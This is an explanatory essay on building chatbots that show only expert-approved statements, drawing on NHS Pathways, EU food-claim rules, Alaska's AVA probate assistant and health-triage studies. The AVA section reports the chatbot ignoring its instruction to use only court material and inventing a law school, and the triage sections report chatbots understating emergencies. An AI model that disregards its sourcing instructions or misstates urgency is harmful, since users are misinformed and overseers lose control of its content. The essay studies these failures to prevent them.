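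The team can also refuse a change. After a patient who had undergone neurosurgery died in February 2025, the London Ambulance Service recommended adding neurosurgery to the notes that help advisors choose between pathways. NHS England declined because the system works from symptoms and can't include a question for every procedure. It pointed to an existing question about operations in the last seven days and a separate route for patients with discharge instructions, and promised to review the training for that route. This answer is defensible because every added question slows down all the other calls, but the seven-day question doesn't come up in every assessment. The Pathways team formally received the case only on July 30, 2026, 17 months after the death, and a 24-hour target doesn't shorten the delay before a problem is reported.

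Schmitt-Thompson updates its protocols once a year. Its office-hours set has 265 protocols for children and 268 for adults. The company says they cover over 98 percent of medical calls, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Customers get copies with every change marked. *Tips for Reviewing and Implementing STCC Annual Telehealth Updates* (Book, Feirer and Maynard, 2026) recommends that a call centre's medical director approve major changes before nurses use them. It also mentions the option of installing the update and reviewing it while nurses are already using it. A closed set can't be updated this way, because the argument for its safety requires approval before use.

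Book and colleagues count edits to search words as minor changes that customers don't need to review. That may be fine for a nurse, who will notice if the wrong protocol comes up. In a chatbot, a changed search word could send users to the wrong claim, so the team should rerun its tests after even a small edit. Local changes are also risky because altering one protocol can make it inconsistent with others, as Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns.

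For this reason, a team should publish the whole set under a version number and not let people edit live records one at a time. It should keep every old version and log the version number with each answer. If a voter complains in November about something they read in September, the team can then look up the exact text.

### The EU's list of approved food claims

The European Union has applied something close to a closed set to human speakers for well over a decade. Under Regulation 1924/2006, a company may claim on a label or in an advert that a food benefits health only if the claim is on an official list. The main list is in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012).

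Each entry resembles a claim record. In the entry for activated charcoal, the claim is that the substance "contributes to reducing excessive flatulence after eating". A company may use the claim only if a portion contains one gram of charcoal, and it must tell consumers to take one gram at least half an hour before the meal and another shortly after. The table also gives the number of the scientific opinion behind the claim.

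Member states, mostly on behalf of their food industries, put forward far more claims than the list now contains:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims that member states supplied | Over 44,000 |
| Entries after the Commission consolidated them | 4,637 |
| Entries that EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, had assessed by June 2011 | 2,758 |
| Entries refused by the time of the first list | About 1,600 |
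| Claims authorised in the first list, in May 2012 | 222, covering about 500 entries |

The first three figures come from EFSA's *Health claims (art. 13)* and the last two from EUbusiness. The European Commission dates the work from mid-2006 to mid-2012, and the list applied from that December. About a quarter of the roughly 2,100 entries decided by then were successful. A voting service that drafts its claims from statutes should have a much higher share approved, because food companies had a commercial reason to submit weak claims. But the work took six years, which is a reason to decide what a claim set is for before asking everybody for suggestions.

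EFSA judged the science behind each claim, and the Commission decided whether to authorise it. In 2015 the Commission refused several claims about glucose and normal energy metabolism because they would have encouraged people to eat sugar, even though EFSA had accepted the evidence. A closed set also needs both decisions, since the expert who knows whether a claim is true may not be the best judge of whether the service should make it.

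The regulation lets a company reword a claim if the new wording means the same thing to consumers and expresses the same link between the food and health. The original conditions still apply. For example, the list contains the claim that vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system. "Vitamin C helps your immune system work normally" would probably be acceptable, but "Vitamin C boosts your immune system" claims more than EFSA approved. National authorities judge such cases, usually after the product is on sale, whereas a chatbot has to decide before the user sees the answer.

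The list also leaves out a large group of claims about plant-based substances, which have been on hold since 2010, and companies can keep using many of them under transitional rules. Jukes, a food-law specialist at the University of Reading, puts the number at about 1,500, while *Food labels are misleading, says European Court of Auditors* in The Brussels Times gives about 2,000. The auditors still listed these claims as unresolved in 2025 (Pentus-Rosimannus, *Food labelling in the EU*, 2025). A chatbot team can avoid this by keeping every claim out of the set until somebody approves it, however long the queue gets.

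### When an approved claim is wrong

If 400 people a day see a wrong record, it will misinform up to 33,600 people before the team fixes it in the next 12-week release. If the team withdraws it within 24 hours of publication, it will misinform about 400. Detecting errors quickly therefore matters more than shortening the release cycle, and each answer should include an easy way to report a problem.

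General chatbots also repeat mistakes, as when five gave the same wrong Arizona deadline. But with a closed set, the team can correct the mistake in one place and use its log to find the conversations that included the bad record. The team can then tell affected users about the mistake if they left contact details.

People who already know what a question means can easily miss that it is unclear. Clinicians had approved the wording of an NHS Pathways question about vomiting and diarrhoea, but a coroner looking into the death of a 17-year-old found that patients might not understand it, according to Pulse's *Coroner calls for changes to NHS 111 following death of young adult*. The coroner thought different treatment was unlikely to have saved him. A few ordinary users should read each record before it goes live.

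Existing services differ in who is responsible. Schmitt-Thompson's guide makes the supervising doctor responsible for all the medical advice that nurses give, even though the company wrote the protocols. The UK health department owns NHS Pathways, and NHS England runs it as a registered medical device, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*. OpenAI calls election officials the authority on voting rules, but it doesn't describe any step in which they approve ChatGPT's answers to voters.

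An organisation that runs a chatbot should expect to be held responsible for the chatbot's statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Within the organisation, the approver is responsible for the truth of each statement they approve. Someone else must be responsible for monitoring the law and withdrawing records, and must have the authority to withdraw them at any time, including weekends. When an approver leaves, another expert should recheck and sign their records.

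## Keeping the model's output within the approved set

An expert's approval protects users only if the chatbot cannot say anything else. The bindings a team can choose from differ mainly in how much of the final text a language model writes. From strictest to loosest, they are:

| Binding | What the model produces | What the team can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | A category for the question | Somebody approved every possible reply as a whole |
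| Entry or line numbers | One or more numbers | Every passage on the screen matches approved text |
| Templates | A choice of template, sometimes with values for its slots | Everything outside the slots matches approved text |
| Checked rephrasing | A full draft | Every draft that users see has passed a checker |
| Instruction only | The final answer | Nothing about the answer's content |

Sorting and entry numbers are both forms of word-for-word display, because the model writes none of the text that users read.

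Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), a list that Alaska's court system used to test a probate chatbot called AVA, includes the question "How do I sell my dad's car if it's not in my name?" A complete record for this question must draw on two official pages. The Alaska Court System's *Collecting Personal Property without a Court Case* explains that a "successor", such as an heir, can sometimes collect a dead person's belongings with a signed form, P-110, and lists five conditions, but it doesn't mention selling a car. The Alaska DMV's *Deceased Owner* adds that successors must put the car's title in their own name before they sell it, but omits the court's condition about land and buildings.

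Suppose a probate lawyer approves this one:

> If your father was the car's only owner, you may be able to transfer it without a probate case by using form P-110. You must be his successor, and all of these must be true:
> - He died at least 30 days ago.
> - Nobody has asked a court to appoint a personal representative.
> - He owned no land or buildings, except any that passed automatically to someone else.
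> - His vehicles were worth $100,000 or less after debts.
> - His other property was worth $50,000 or less after debts.
>
> You must title the car in your own name before you sell it. You must pass on anything that belongs to other heirs or beneficiaries.

### A fixed reply for each kind of question

With sorting, writers compose a complete reply for each category of question. The model assigns each user message to one category, and software shows that category's reply. The model's output is only a label, so a small classifier may be enough. Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, relied on human-written replies for years.

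A service with 80 categories has 80 possible replies, and a reviewer can read each one exactly as users will see it. The model can still choose the wrong category, and it handles compound questions badly. Someone who asks whether they need probate and how to sell the car will get an answer to only one of those questions, unless the writers wrote a reply for that combination.

The categories must include "none of these", or the model will have to pick a category even when none fits. In *SafeLLM*, a study of hospital guidelines, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) told their model to pick the closest topic if none matched. That was reasonable in a test where every question had a matching guideline. In a public probate service, the same instruction could send someone who asks about their father's boat to the record about cars. Alaska doesn't count boats towards the vehicle limit, so the user might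 apply the wrong test to the estate.

### Showing stored text by number

Entry numbers give the model more freedom, because it can look at the records themselves and return more than one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software searches the set for records that might be relevant.
2. It gives them to the model, each with a unique identifier.
3. The model returns the identifiers of the records that answer the question.
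4. Software rejects any identifier that isn't in the current version or belongs to an expired record.
5. Software fetches the stored text and displays it.

For the car question, the model might return "AK-car-affidavit, version 1", and the user would see the lawyer's text. If the model invented an identifier, such as "AK-car-sale", the lookup would fail and the software would show a fixed message instead. The software can also prevent invented identifiers by blocking, as the model writes, any text that would not continue a valid identifier. This doesn't make the model more likely to choose the right identifier.

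Search software has long returned existing text. In 2024 Matthew Yeung and colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, adapted this idea to chatbots under the name "deterministic quoting". Their model wrote an answer with quotations, each labelled with a reference to its source. Software then used the reference to look up the original passage and showed it in a blue box in place of the model's version. The boxed passages could not contain anything made up, because no model had rewritten them.

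In a small test with 60 questions, every boxed passage was genuine. The quotations were relevant 92 percent of the time, about the same as the 90 percent for ordinary RAG. But Yeung's model also wrote commentary around the boxes, and 2 percent of answers had something made up there, compared with 12 percent for ordinary RAG. The difference is between roughly one answer and seven, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A closed set can't include such commentary. A false sentence may be more convincing next to a genuine official quotation than on its own.

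Letting the model return several records also weakens the guarantee. A set of 300 records allows 300 possible answers if the model returns one record at a time, but about 4.5 million if it may return up to three, even ignoring order. Nobody can read that many. A cautious team would allow one record per answer and write a combined record where users often need two.

### How well models find the right text

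Researchers usually measure this with precision and recall. Recall is the share of the needed text that the software shows, and precision is the share of the shown text that the user needed. Suppose three lines of a guideline answer a question, and the software shows seven lines, including those three. Recall is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 and precision is 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. Low recall means that users miss something they need. Low precision means that they have to pick out the answer themselves. F1 combines the two:

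*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

In this example F1 is 0.60, below the ordinary average of 0.71. The formula gives more weight to the lower of the two figures being averaged, so a system can't get a good F1 by showing everything.

*Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot at University College London Hospitals that answered doctors' questions from six of the hospital's guidelines, which averaged 47 lines each. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, picked a guideline and then line numbers from it, and software displayed those lines. Average recall was 1.00. Precision averaged 0.43, ranging from 0.10 for questions about a hot, swollen joint to 0.85 for pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart.

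The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because it covers only 18 questions, and the researchers combined five runs of the model on each. If software keeps every line that any run picked, a line is lost only if all five runs miss it. If one run misses a line 20 percent of the time, five independent runs would all miss it only 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵). Real runs are unlikely to be independent, since the same confusing wording can mislead the model every time. Combining runs also adds irrelevant lines.

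Seven doctors then tried the chatbot, running each question only once because of the hospital's connection. One of 39 answers to set questions had a major omission. Doctors also seem to have written 16 questions themselves, and one of the answers to those had a major omission too. The chatbot took about a third of the time doctors needed to find the answer in the guideline.

The researchers accepted the low precision because doctors can filter the results. When asked for the dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure, the chatbot displayed blood-pressure targets for three different periods before the dose. A doctor can skip to the dose, but a grieving relative who gets seven passages about probate may not know which ones matter. The software, not the model, also printed a fixed line above the extracted text telling the reader to follow the steps below. That line turns whatever follows into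 an instruction, including lines that the model picked by mistake. So an approver needs to check headings, greetings and link labels together with the records.

SafeLLM, from much of the same team, is a larger test. Its title presents extraction as an alternative to rewriting, but every method in the comparison selects or copies text from the guidelines. The results therefore don't show how many errors a rewriting model would have made. They do show how much the choice of text depends on the method. In one, the model returned line numbers. In another, "Safety", it copied out the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely. Three clinicians rated both on 96 questions about acute care:

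| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 60 | 49 |
| Minor omission | 8 | 18 |
| Major omission | 0 | 16 |
| Minor addition | 22 | 12 |
| Major addition | 6 | 1 |

The method made 16 major omissions in 96 answers, which is a bad result for a system designed around safety. In response to one question about treating pericarditis, it left out a second drug that protects the stomach and the follow-up with a heart specialist. Quoting text word for word doesn't by itself make an answer safe, because every sentence can be correct while important information is missing.

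However, the comparison doesn't prove that line numbers cause fewer omissions. The prompt for line numbers told the model to pick as many relevant lines as possible and to include doubtful ones, while the other prompt asked for as few sentences as possible. Those instructions probably explain at least part of the difference. By the rule of three, zero omissions in 96 answers is also compatible with a true omission rate of about 3 percent. The raters co-wrote the study, and they fully agreed about completeness on only six of the 12 questions that all three rated.

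Line numbers worked much worse on long documents. On complete national guidelines, which averaged more than 5,000 words, the share of displayed words that belonged in the answer fell to between 15 and 29 percent, depending on the model. One model displayed an average of 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. Another method often found more of the needed text in these documents. The model drafted an answer from memory, then picked guideline sentences that supported or corrected the draft. The user saw only the guideline sentences, so errors in the draft could affect which sentences appeared but were never displayed.

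In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of highlighting the words in a research paper passage that answered a search query. In 53 of the 100 query-passage pairs, the passage contained no answer. The best system, a small model that the team trained for the task, reached an F1 of 53.6 percent, with a precision of 65.4 percent and a recall of 45.4 percent. The best large language model reached an F1 of 48.7 percent.

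The best system missed more than half of the words that people had highlighted, although its design prevented it from making up text. Some of these misses reflect disagreement about what counts as an answer. The annotators had to judge papers outside their specialities, and the team could not properly measure how often two people would highlight the same words. The queries were also synthetic.

The results for passages without an answer matter more for a closed set, because users will ask questions that no record covers. One large model returned nothing for only 35 of the 100 passages, so it must have highlighted something in at least 18 of the 53 that had no answer. The team's model returned nothing for 60, so it rejected at least seven passages that did contain an answer. Both mistakes would occur in a public service, where the first would show users an irrelevant record and the second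 would send them away when an answer exists.

A closed set should make the task easier than it was in these studies. All three systems had to extract answers from documents written for other purposes, and a badly chosen extract can omit an exception. A claim record is already an answer, and software displays all of it or none, which prevents this error. However, none of the studies tested whether a model picks the right record for members of the public, who describe their problems less precisely than doctors do.

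### Templates with slots

Some answers contain a date or place that depends on the user. In a template such as "You can sign form P-110 on or after [date]", software can fill the slot by adding 30 days to the date of death. If the father died on November 3, 2026, the software fills in December 3.

The software does the arithmetic reliably, but the model may give it the wrong date. If the user writes "Dad died on the 3rd", the model has to work out the month, and if it gets the month wrong, the software's answer will be wrong too. It's safer to have the user choose the date from a calendar. The template can also repeat the date ("Because your father died on November 3, 2026..."), so the user has a chance to notice a mistake.

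A slot should accept only values from a fixed list or the result of a calculation. If the model can write free text in a slot, it can turn an approved sentence into an unapproved claim. For example, "You can file this form at [place]" becomes a new claim if the model fills the slot with "any post office".

Fixed values also let the team check every sentence that a template can produce. A registration-deadline template with 50 states and three methods produces 150 sentences. Software can print them all in a few seconds, and a reviewer would soon notice that the ones for North Dakota are wrong, because the state has no voter registration. Someone who reviewed only the template could easily miss that error.

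### Rephrasing with a checker

The long record about the car is correct, but it doesn't sound like a reply to a son who asked how to sell it. With checked rephrasing, the answer might begin with "Not straight away" and then explain the steps. The process works like this:

1. The model picks a record, as in word-for-word display.
2. It drafts an answer from that record.
3. Software splits the draft into single statements.
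4. A checker tests whether the record *entails* each statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the record is true.
5. If every statement passes, the user sees the draft. Otherwise, software shows the stored text.

The checker can be a classifier trained on pairs of texts or a second language model with instructions for the task. It typically labels each statement as supported by the record, contradicted by it, or neither. With a closed set, the system must also reject statements in the third group, even true ones, because nobody has approved them.

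Here is what a good checker would do with some possible statements about the car:

| Statement in the draft | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your dad must have died at least 30 days ago." | Pass | It gives the same condition in new words |
| "You can sell the car as soon as you've signed the form." | Fail | The record requires a new title first |
| "The transfer usually takes two weeks." | Fail | The record doesn't give a time |
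| "You can use the form if his vehicles were worth $100,000 or less." | Fail | Four other conditions must hold too |
| "Because only your dad owned the car, you can use the form." | Fail | The user didn't say whether anyone else owned it |

The statement about $100,000 is the hardest to catch, because everything in it comes from the record. A checker that only matched words and numbers would pass it.

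The entailment check also misses omitted sentences, because it tests only whether the draft follows from the record. If the draft leaves out the sentence about titling the car, the rest still follows from the record, so the draft passes and the son finds a buyer for a car he can't yet sell. A good checker will catch a condition dropped from an "if" sentence, because that makes the claim stronger, but dropping a whole sentence only makes the answer weaker. To catch these omissions, the team can mark the essential statements in each record and run a second check on whether the draft entails each of them.

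No checker is perfect, so checked rephrasing replaces a guarantee with an error rate. Suppose the model writes 1,000 drafts and 50 of them add something unapproved. The checker catches 90 percent of those and wrongly blocks 6 percent of the rest:

| | Checker passes | Checker blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft adds something unapproved | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Draft adds nothing | 893 | 57 | 950 |
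| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

With the checker, five bad drafts reach users, about 0.6 percent of the drafts users see, compared with 5 percent without it. The checker also blocks 57 good drafts, more than half of all the drafts it blocks.

If the service refuses to answer in those 57 cases, people leave without information that was ready for them. If it shows the stored text instead, they get the same content in stiffer wording, so the team can use a much stricter checker. A checker that caught 98 percent of bad drafts and blocked 30 percent of good ones would let through one bad draft and replace 285 good ones with stored text. That tradeoff seems reasonable in legal help or triage.

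Having the model try again after a failed check is riskier than showing the stored text. Suppose the model misreads a record and makes the same mistake in every draft. If the checker has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the mistake each time, the chance that the mistake gets through within five attempts is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Showing the stored text after the first failure keeps the chance at 10 percent.

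Published results give only a rough idea of how good checkers are. LettuceDetect, a checker by Kovács and Recski, reached an F1 of 79 percent at spotting answers with unsupported content in RAGTruth, a collection of hand-annotated RAG answers. If its precision and recall were about equal, it missed roughly one bad answer in five, twice the miss rate of the checker in the example. LettuceDetect is a small model from early 2025, and a current large model may well do better.

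F1 also depends on how common bad answers are, so a benchmark score doesn't carry over to a service. In the example, the checker's precision is 45 ÷ 102, or 44 percent, and its F1 is 59 percent. If the same checker were given 1,000 answers of which a third were bad, it would catch 300 bad answers and wrongly block 40 good ones, so its precision would be 88 percent and its F1 89 percent. A team should ask for the share of bad answers that the checker catches and the share of good answers that it blocks.

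The team can measure both on its own records. Suppose an expert plants one error in each of 200 correct drafts, perhaps by changing a deadline, dropping a condition or replacing "must" with "can". If the checker catches 180, it probably catches between 86 and 94 percent of such errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes, so the team should add real mistakes as it finds them. Using different models for drafting and checking also helps, because a model that misreads a condition while drafting may misread it the same way while checking.

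### Telling the model to use only the supplied documents

In the least strict method, the developer gives the model a set of documents, usually through RAG, and instructs it to use only those. Users see whatever the model writes. Software can check that the links in the answer lead to real pages, but no step compares the answer's sentences with an approved text.

Many public services work roughly this way because it is quick to build and handles unexpected questions. GOV.UK Chat also generates its answers. It received 26,000 questions in two pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The Litigant Portal, a tool for people who go to court without a lawyer, lets users choose between a step-by-step path with buttons and an AI assistant. Both options use the same court-provided content, according to Frank's *A Summer of Site Visits*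 (2026). Their sources are therefore equally good, but a court would have to ask separately how the tool controls the assistant's wording.

Developers can get high accuracy this way with enough work. Beagle Plus, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, scored 70 percent in early trials with GPT-3.5 and 90 percent with GPT-4, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. It had also reinforced the false belief that private car sales are always final. Accuracy reached 99 percent after its developers improved the retrieval, filtered the answers and added review by lawyers. At that rate, a service that answers 1,000 questions a month still gives about ten wrong answers.

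### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system started building AVA, the Alaska Virtual Assistant, to help people settle a relative's estate without a lawyer. Its staff already explained family law by phone, and it wanted a cheap chatbot that would do something similar for probate. The National Center for State Courts provided a grant, and the company LawDroid built the software. The project was supposed to take three months but had taken more than 15 by January 2026, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026).

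AVA uses what Thomson Reuters calls enhanced retrieval augmented generation, with the court's material as its source. The team told it to use only that material, but it also used outside information. When testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, a state that has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts who worked on the project, told NBC News that the team had trouble with such inventions "regardless of the model". LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, then worked extensively to restrict the chatbot to the relevant parts of the court's probate documents.

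The invented law school shows why an instruction only weakly constrains a model. In most US states, suggesting a law school would be ordinary advice, and the model was trained on a lot of text that gives such advice. The instruction weakens that pattern but doesn't remove it. With word-for-word display, AVA couldn't have made this mistake, because nobody would have approved a record about a school that doesn't exist.

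The team also found problems that had nothing to do with facts. Early versions offered condolences, but people in user tests were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the developers removed the condolences. A fixed set would have made this problem easy to spot, since a reviewer would have seen the same sentence at the top of reply after reply.

Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, describes how the court's staff tested AVA with 91 questions they had written. They recorded each answer and judged how accurate and clear it was, and LawDroid made changes. The whole test took too long because a person had to read every answer, so the team cut it to 16 questions, which is far too few to estimate an error rate. They chose some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that the team expected people to ask often.

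The cut also removed whole types of question. The long list that Court Leader published has 89 numbered questions, including a few duplicates. Some test how AVA responds outside its subject, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me." The short list has no questions like these. Neither list includes the question of where to get legal help, which prompted AVA's answer about the law school.

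AVA went live in January 2026 with narrower aims. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, told NBC News that the team had wanted to replicate what its human facilitators do, but wasn't confident that a chatbot could, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. She had said that a project like this needed to be "100% accurate". The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that AVA can explain procedures and identify forms but can't tell users what to do in their case. It also warns that AVA may make mistakes and asks users to check each answer against the linked court pages.

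This warning is honest, but it leaves the checking to the people least able to do it. Someone who could easily work through the court's probate pages wouldn't need AVA. Checking may not help with the car either, because AVA draws only on the court's website, and the court's page about collecting property omits the rule that a successor has to title a car before selling it. A user could find that AVA's answer matches that page and still not know about the rule.

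AVA was still available in May 2026 through the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page. The court keeps transcripts and mentions that outside organisations might audit the answers and publish a report, but neither the court nor LawDroid appears to have published any accuracy results. Without such results, nobody outside the project can tell whether the extra year of work solved the problem or only made errors rarer.

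A closed set might have been less work over time. Martin told NBC News that 20 questions cost about 11 cents to run under one setup, and most of the effort went into reading answers. Staff could have written and approved a record for each question on the long list that has a settled answer. Other questions, such as what to do when siblings are fighting over an estate, would have needed a referral to a person. Approving a record probably takes longer than marking one answer, but AVA's team has to mark its answers again whenever it changes the prompt or a developer retires the model.

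## Choosing the right statement for the user's situation

Even if the binding works perfectly, the service can still make a selection error, which means showing a record that an expert has approved but that doesn't fit the user's question or situation. Medical triage shows the problem most clearly, because a triage service may need only five or six outcomes, from "Call an ambulance now" to "You can treat this at home". A doctor could approve them all in a few minutes, and nearly all the danger is in choosing the wrong one for the user.

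Two volunteers in a University of Oxford study described the same emergency, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned headaches, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the chatbot said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room. A doctor might well approve that advice for a closed set because it is reasonable for a migraine, but a chatbot could then show it, word for word, to someone dying from bleeding around the brain.

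### Counting the errors among 1,000 users

Under-triage means directing someone to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage means directing them to more urgent care. Suppose 1,000 people use a service with three outcomes:

| Care the user needs | Shown "ambulance" | Shown "doctor within three days" | Shown "treat at home" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Doctor within three days | 60 | 340 | 50 | 450 |
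| Treatment at home | 10 | 190 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 110 | 538 | 352 | 1,000 |

The service is right for 680 people, under-triages 60 (8 + 2 + 50) and over-triages 260. Its under-triage rate is only 6 percent, but it misses 10 of the 50 emergencies. A service that told everybody to see a doctor within three days would have a lower under-triage rate, 5 percent, but would miss all 50. So anyone judging a triage service should ask what share of emergencies it misses.

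Over-triage does harm too. Of the 110 people told to call an ambulance, 70 don't need one, and their calls could delay help for the other 40.

Trained staff also make these errors. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency department visits, in which staff gave 32.2 percent of patients the wrong urgency level. Staff rated the urgency too low for only 3.3 percent of patients, so most of their errors were overestimates.

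### How a triage tool gets from symptoms to an outcome

In a fixed question tree, questions about the most dangerous signs usually come first. Each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. NHS Pathways works roughly like this, with a person asking the questions. A reviewer can trace every path through a tree, but information that no question covers has no effect on the outcome, and somebody has to pick the right tree at the start.

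A probabilistic engine estimates how likely various conditions are and updates the estimates after each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of users who report a severe headache have bleeding around the brain. The pain started suddenly for 90 percent of the people with a bleed and 10 percent of the others. If a user reports a sudden start, Bayes' rule gives:

*chance of a bleed = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8 percent*

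If the pain built up gradually, the same calculation gives about 0.1 percent. The engine then needs a threshold for sending people to hospital. If missing a bleed is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the threshold is about 0.5 percent (1 ÷ 201). Here the engine would send the user with sudden pain but not the one whose pain built up gradually. The figure of 200 is a value judgement, so clinicians should choose it and record their reasons.

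In a hybrid, a language model interprets what the patient or nurse wrote, and a fixed engine chooses the outcome. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built one on the Schmitt-Thompson protocols:

1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and main complaint from a nurse's note.
2. Software shortlists some of the 314 adult guidelines, and the model picks one.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no.
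4. Software finds the most urgent question with a "yes" and returns its outcome.

This hybrid chose the correct outcome in 95 percent of 566 written cases. Without the guidelines, the same model chose correctly in 47 percent and over-triaged another 44 percent. But the company that wrote the guidelines also wrote the cases, and it designed each case to test one guideline question.

On two sets of cases from elsewhere, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 41 and 58 percent. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked details a nurse would have asked about. ALLMTS can't ask questions, and it treats anything the note leaves out as absent. In the headache example, if the user didn't say how the pain started, a system that did this would treat the pain as not sudden. The estimated chance of a bleed would drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the user would stay at home.

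Noora Health, a nonprofit, uses a hybrid called TRACE to help its nurses find emergencies among more than 50,000 WhatsApp messages a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model translates each message into English and matches it to a list of 184 symptoms. An engine with 231 rules then determines whether to flag the message. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

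Either the rule or the model's record of the user's message can be wrong. TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women the programme had enrolled as high-risk. In another case, someone asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the model wrongly recorded that the mother had difficulty breathing. The rule worked as written on that record and raised a false alarm.

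### How accurate symptom checkers are

Symptom checkers are apps that ask about symptoms and recommend a level of care. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that the apps' accuracy ranged from 11.5 to 90 percent. Laypeople deciding for themselves scored between 47.3 and 62.4 percent. Results for a single app, Symptomate, ranged from 11.5 to 77.8 percent, so measured accuracy clearly depends heavily on the choice of test cases and methods. On average, the apps recognised 74.5 percent of emergencies but only 42.1 percent of cases that people could treat at home.

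Symptom checker apps did not improve much in their early years. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* tested 22 of them in 2020 on 45 written cases from a 2015 study. Median accuracy was 55.8 percent, compared with 59.1 percent in 2015, and the apps missed more than 40 percent of emergencies.

Tests on real patients are rare. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies in general practice and similar settings and found only four, all of rule-based tools. Under-triage ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent and over-triage from 8 to 29 percent.

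Much of that spread comes from differing definitions. The 2 percent figure includes only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm, while the 17.2 percent figure includes every recommendation that was less urgent than the nurse's. The Finnish team that reported 17.2 percent reviewed 21 critical cases individually and found none in which the error had compromised safety. Another tool caught all ten emergencies among primary-care patients, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could still be about a quarter. None of the studies followed patients for long enough to measure harm. Fixed engines are predictable, but nobody has shown that they are safe in general.

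### The 2026 tests of health chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases in 16 variations each, 960 in total. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), it told people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. It also recommended more urgent care than needed in 65 percent of responses to cases that needed only home care.

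The 52 percent figure comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the chatbot didn't under-triage in any of its 128 responses. So the test shows a serious weakness with illnesses that are still getting worse, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

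The required answer format may also have affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same four emergency cases to six other models. In the original format, 17 percent of the models' responses under-triaged the case. When the models answered rewritten, patient-style messages in free text, 50 percent did, but all of the under-triaging answers recommended same-day care, which the scale counted as too late.

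This matters for a closed set because returning a record's number is also a forced choice. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers, but in none of 25 when it had to pick a letter. It was running in its thinking mode, so letting a model reason first doesn't reliably prevent such a difference. Yet across all 60 cases, models scored 84.4 percent when they had to pick a letter in reply to a patient-style message, and 78.7 percent when they answered in free text. A team can't predict the effect from a model's reputation, so it should test the model in the exact format the service will use.

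More recent chatbots still make dangerous mistakes, and the differences between them are large. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* evaluates 150 answers from each chatbot to questions about breathing and lung problems. Among each chatbot's 50 high-risk answers, 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 understated how urgently care was needed.

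### When ordinary people describe the symptoms

In most of these tests, the model gets a full description prepared in advance, but in the Oxford study ordinary people talked to it themselves. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes this randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario written by doctors, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they liked, mostly a search engine.

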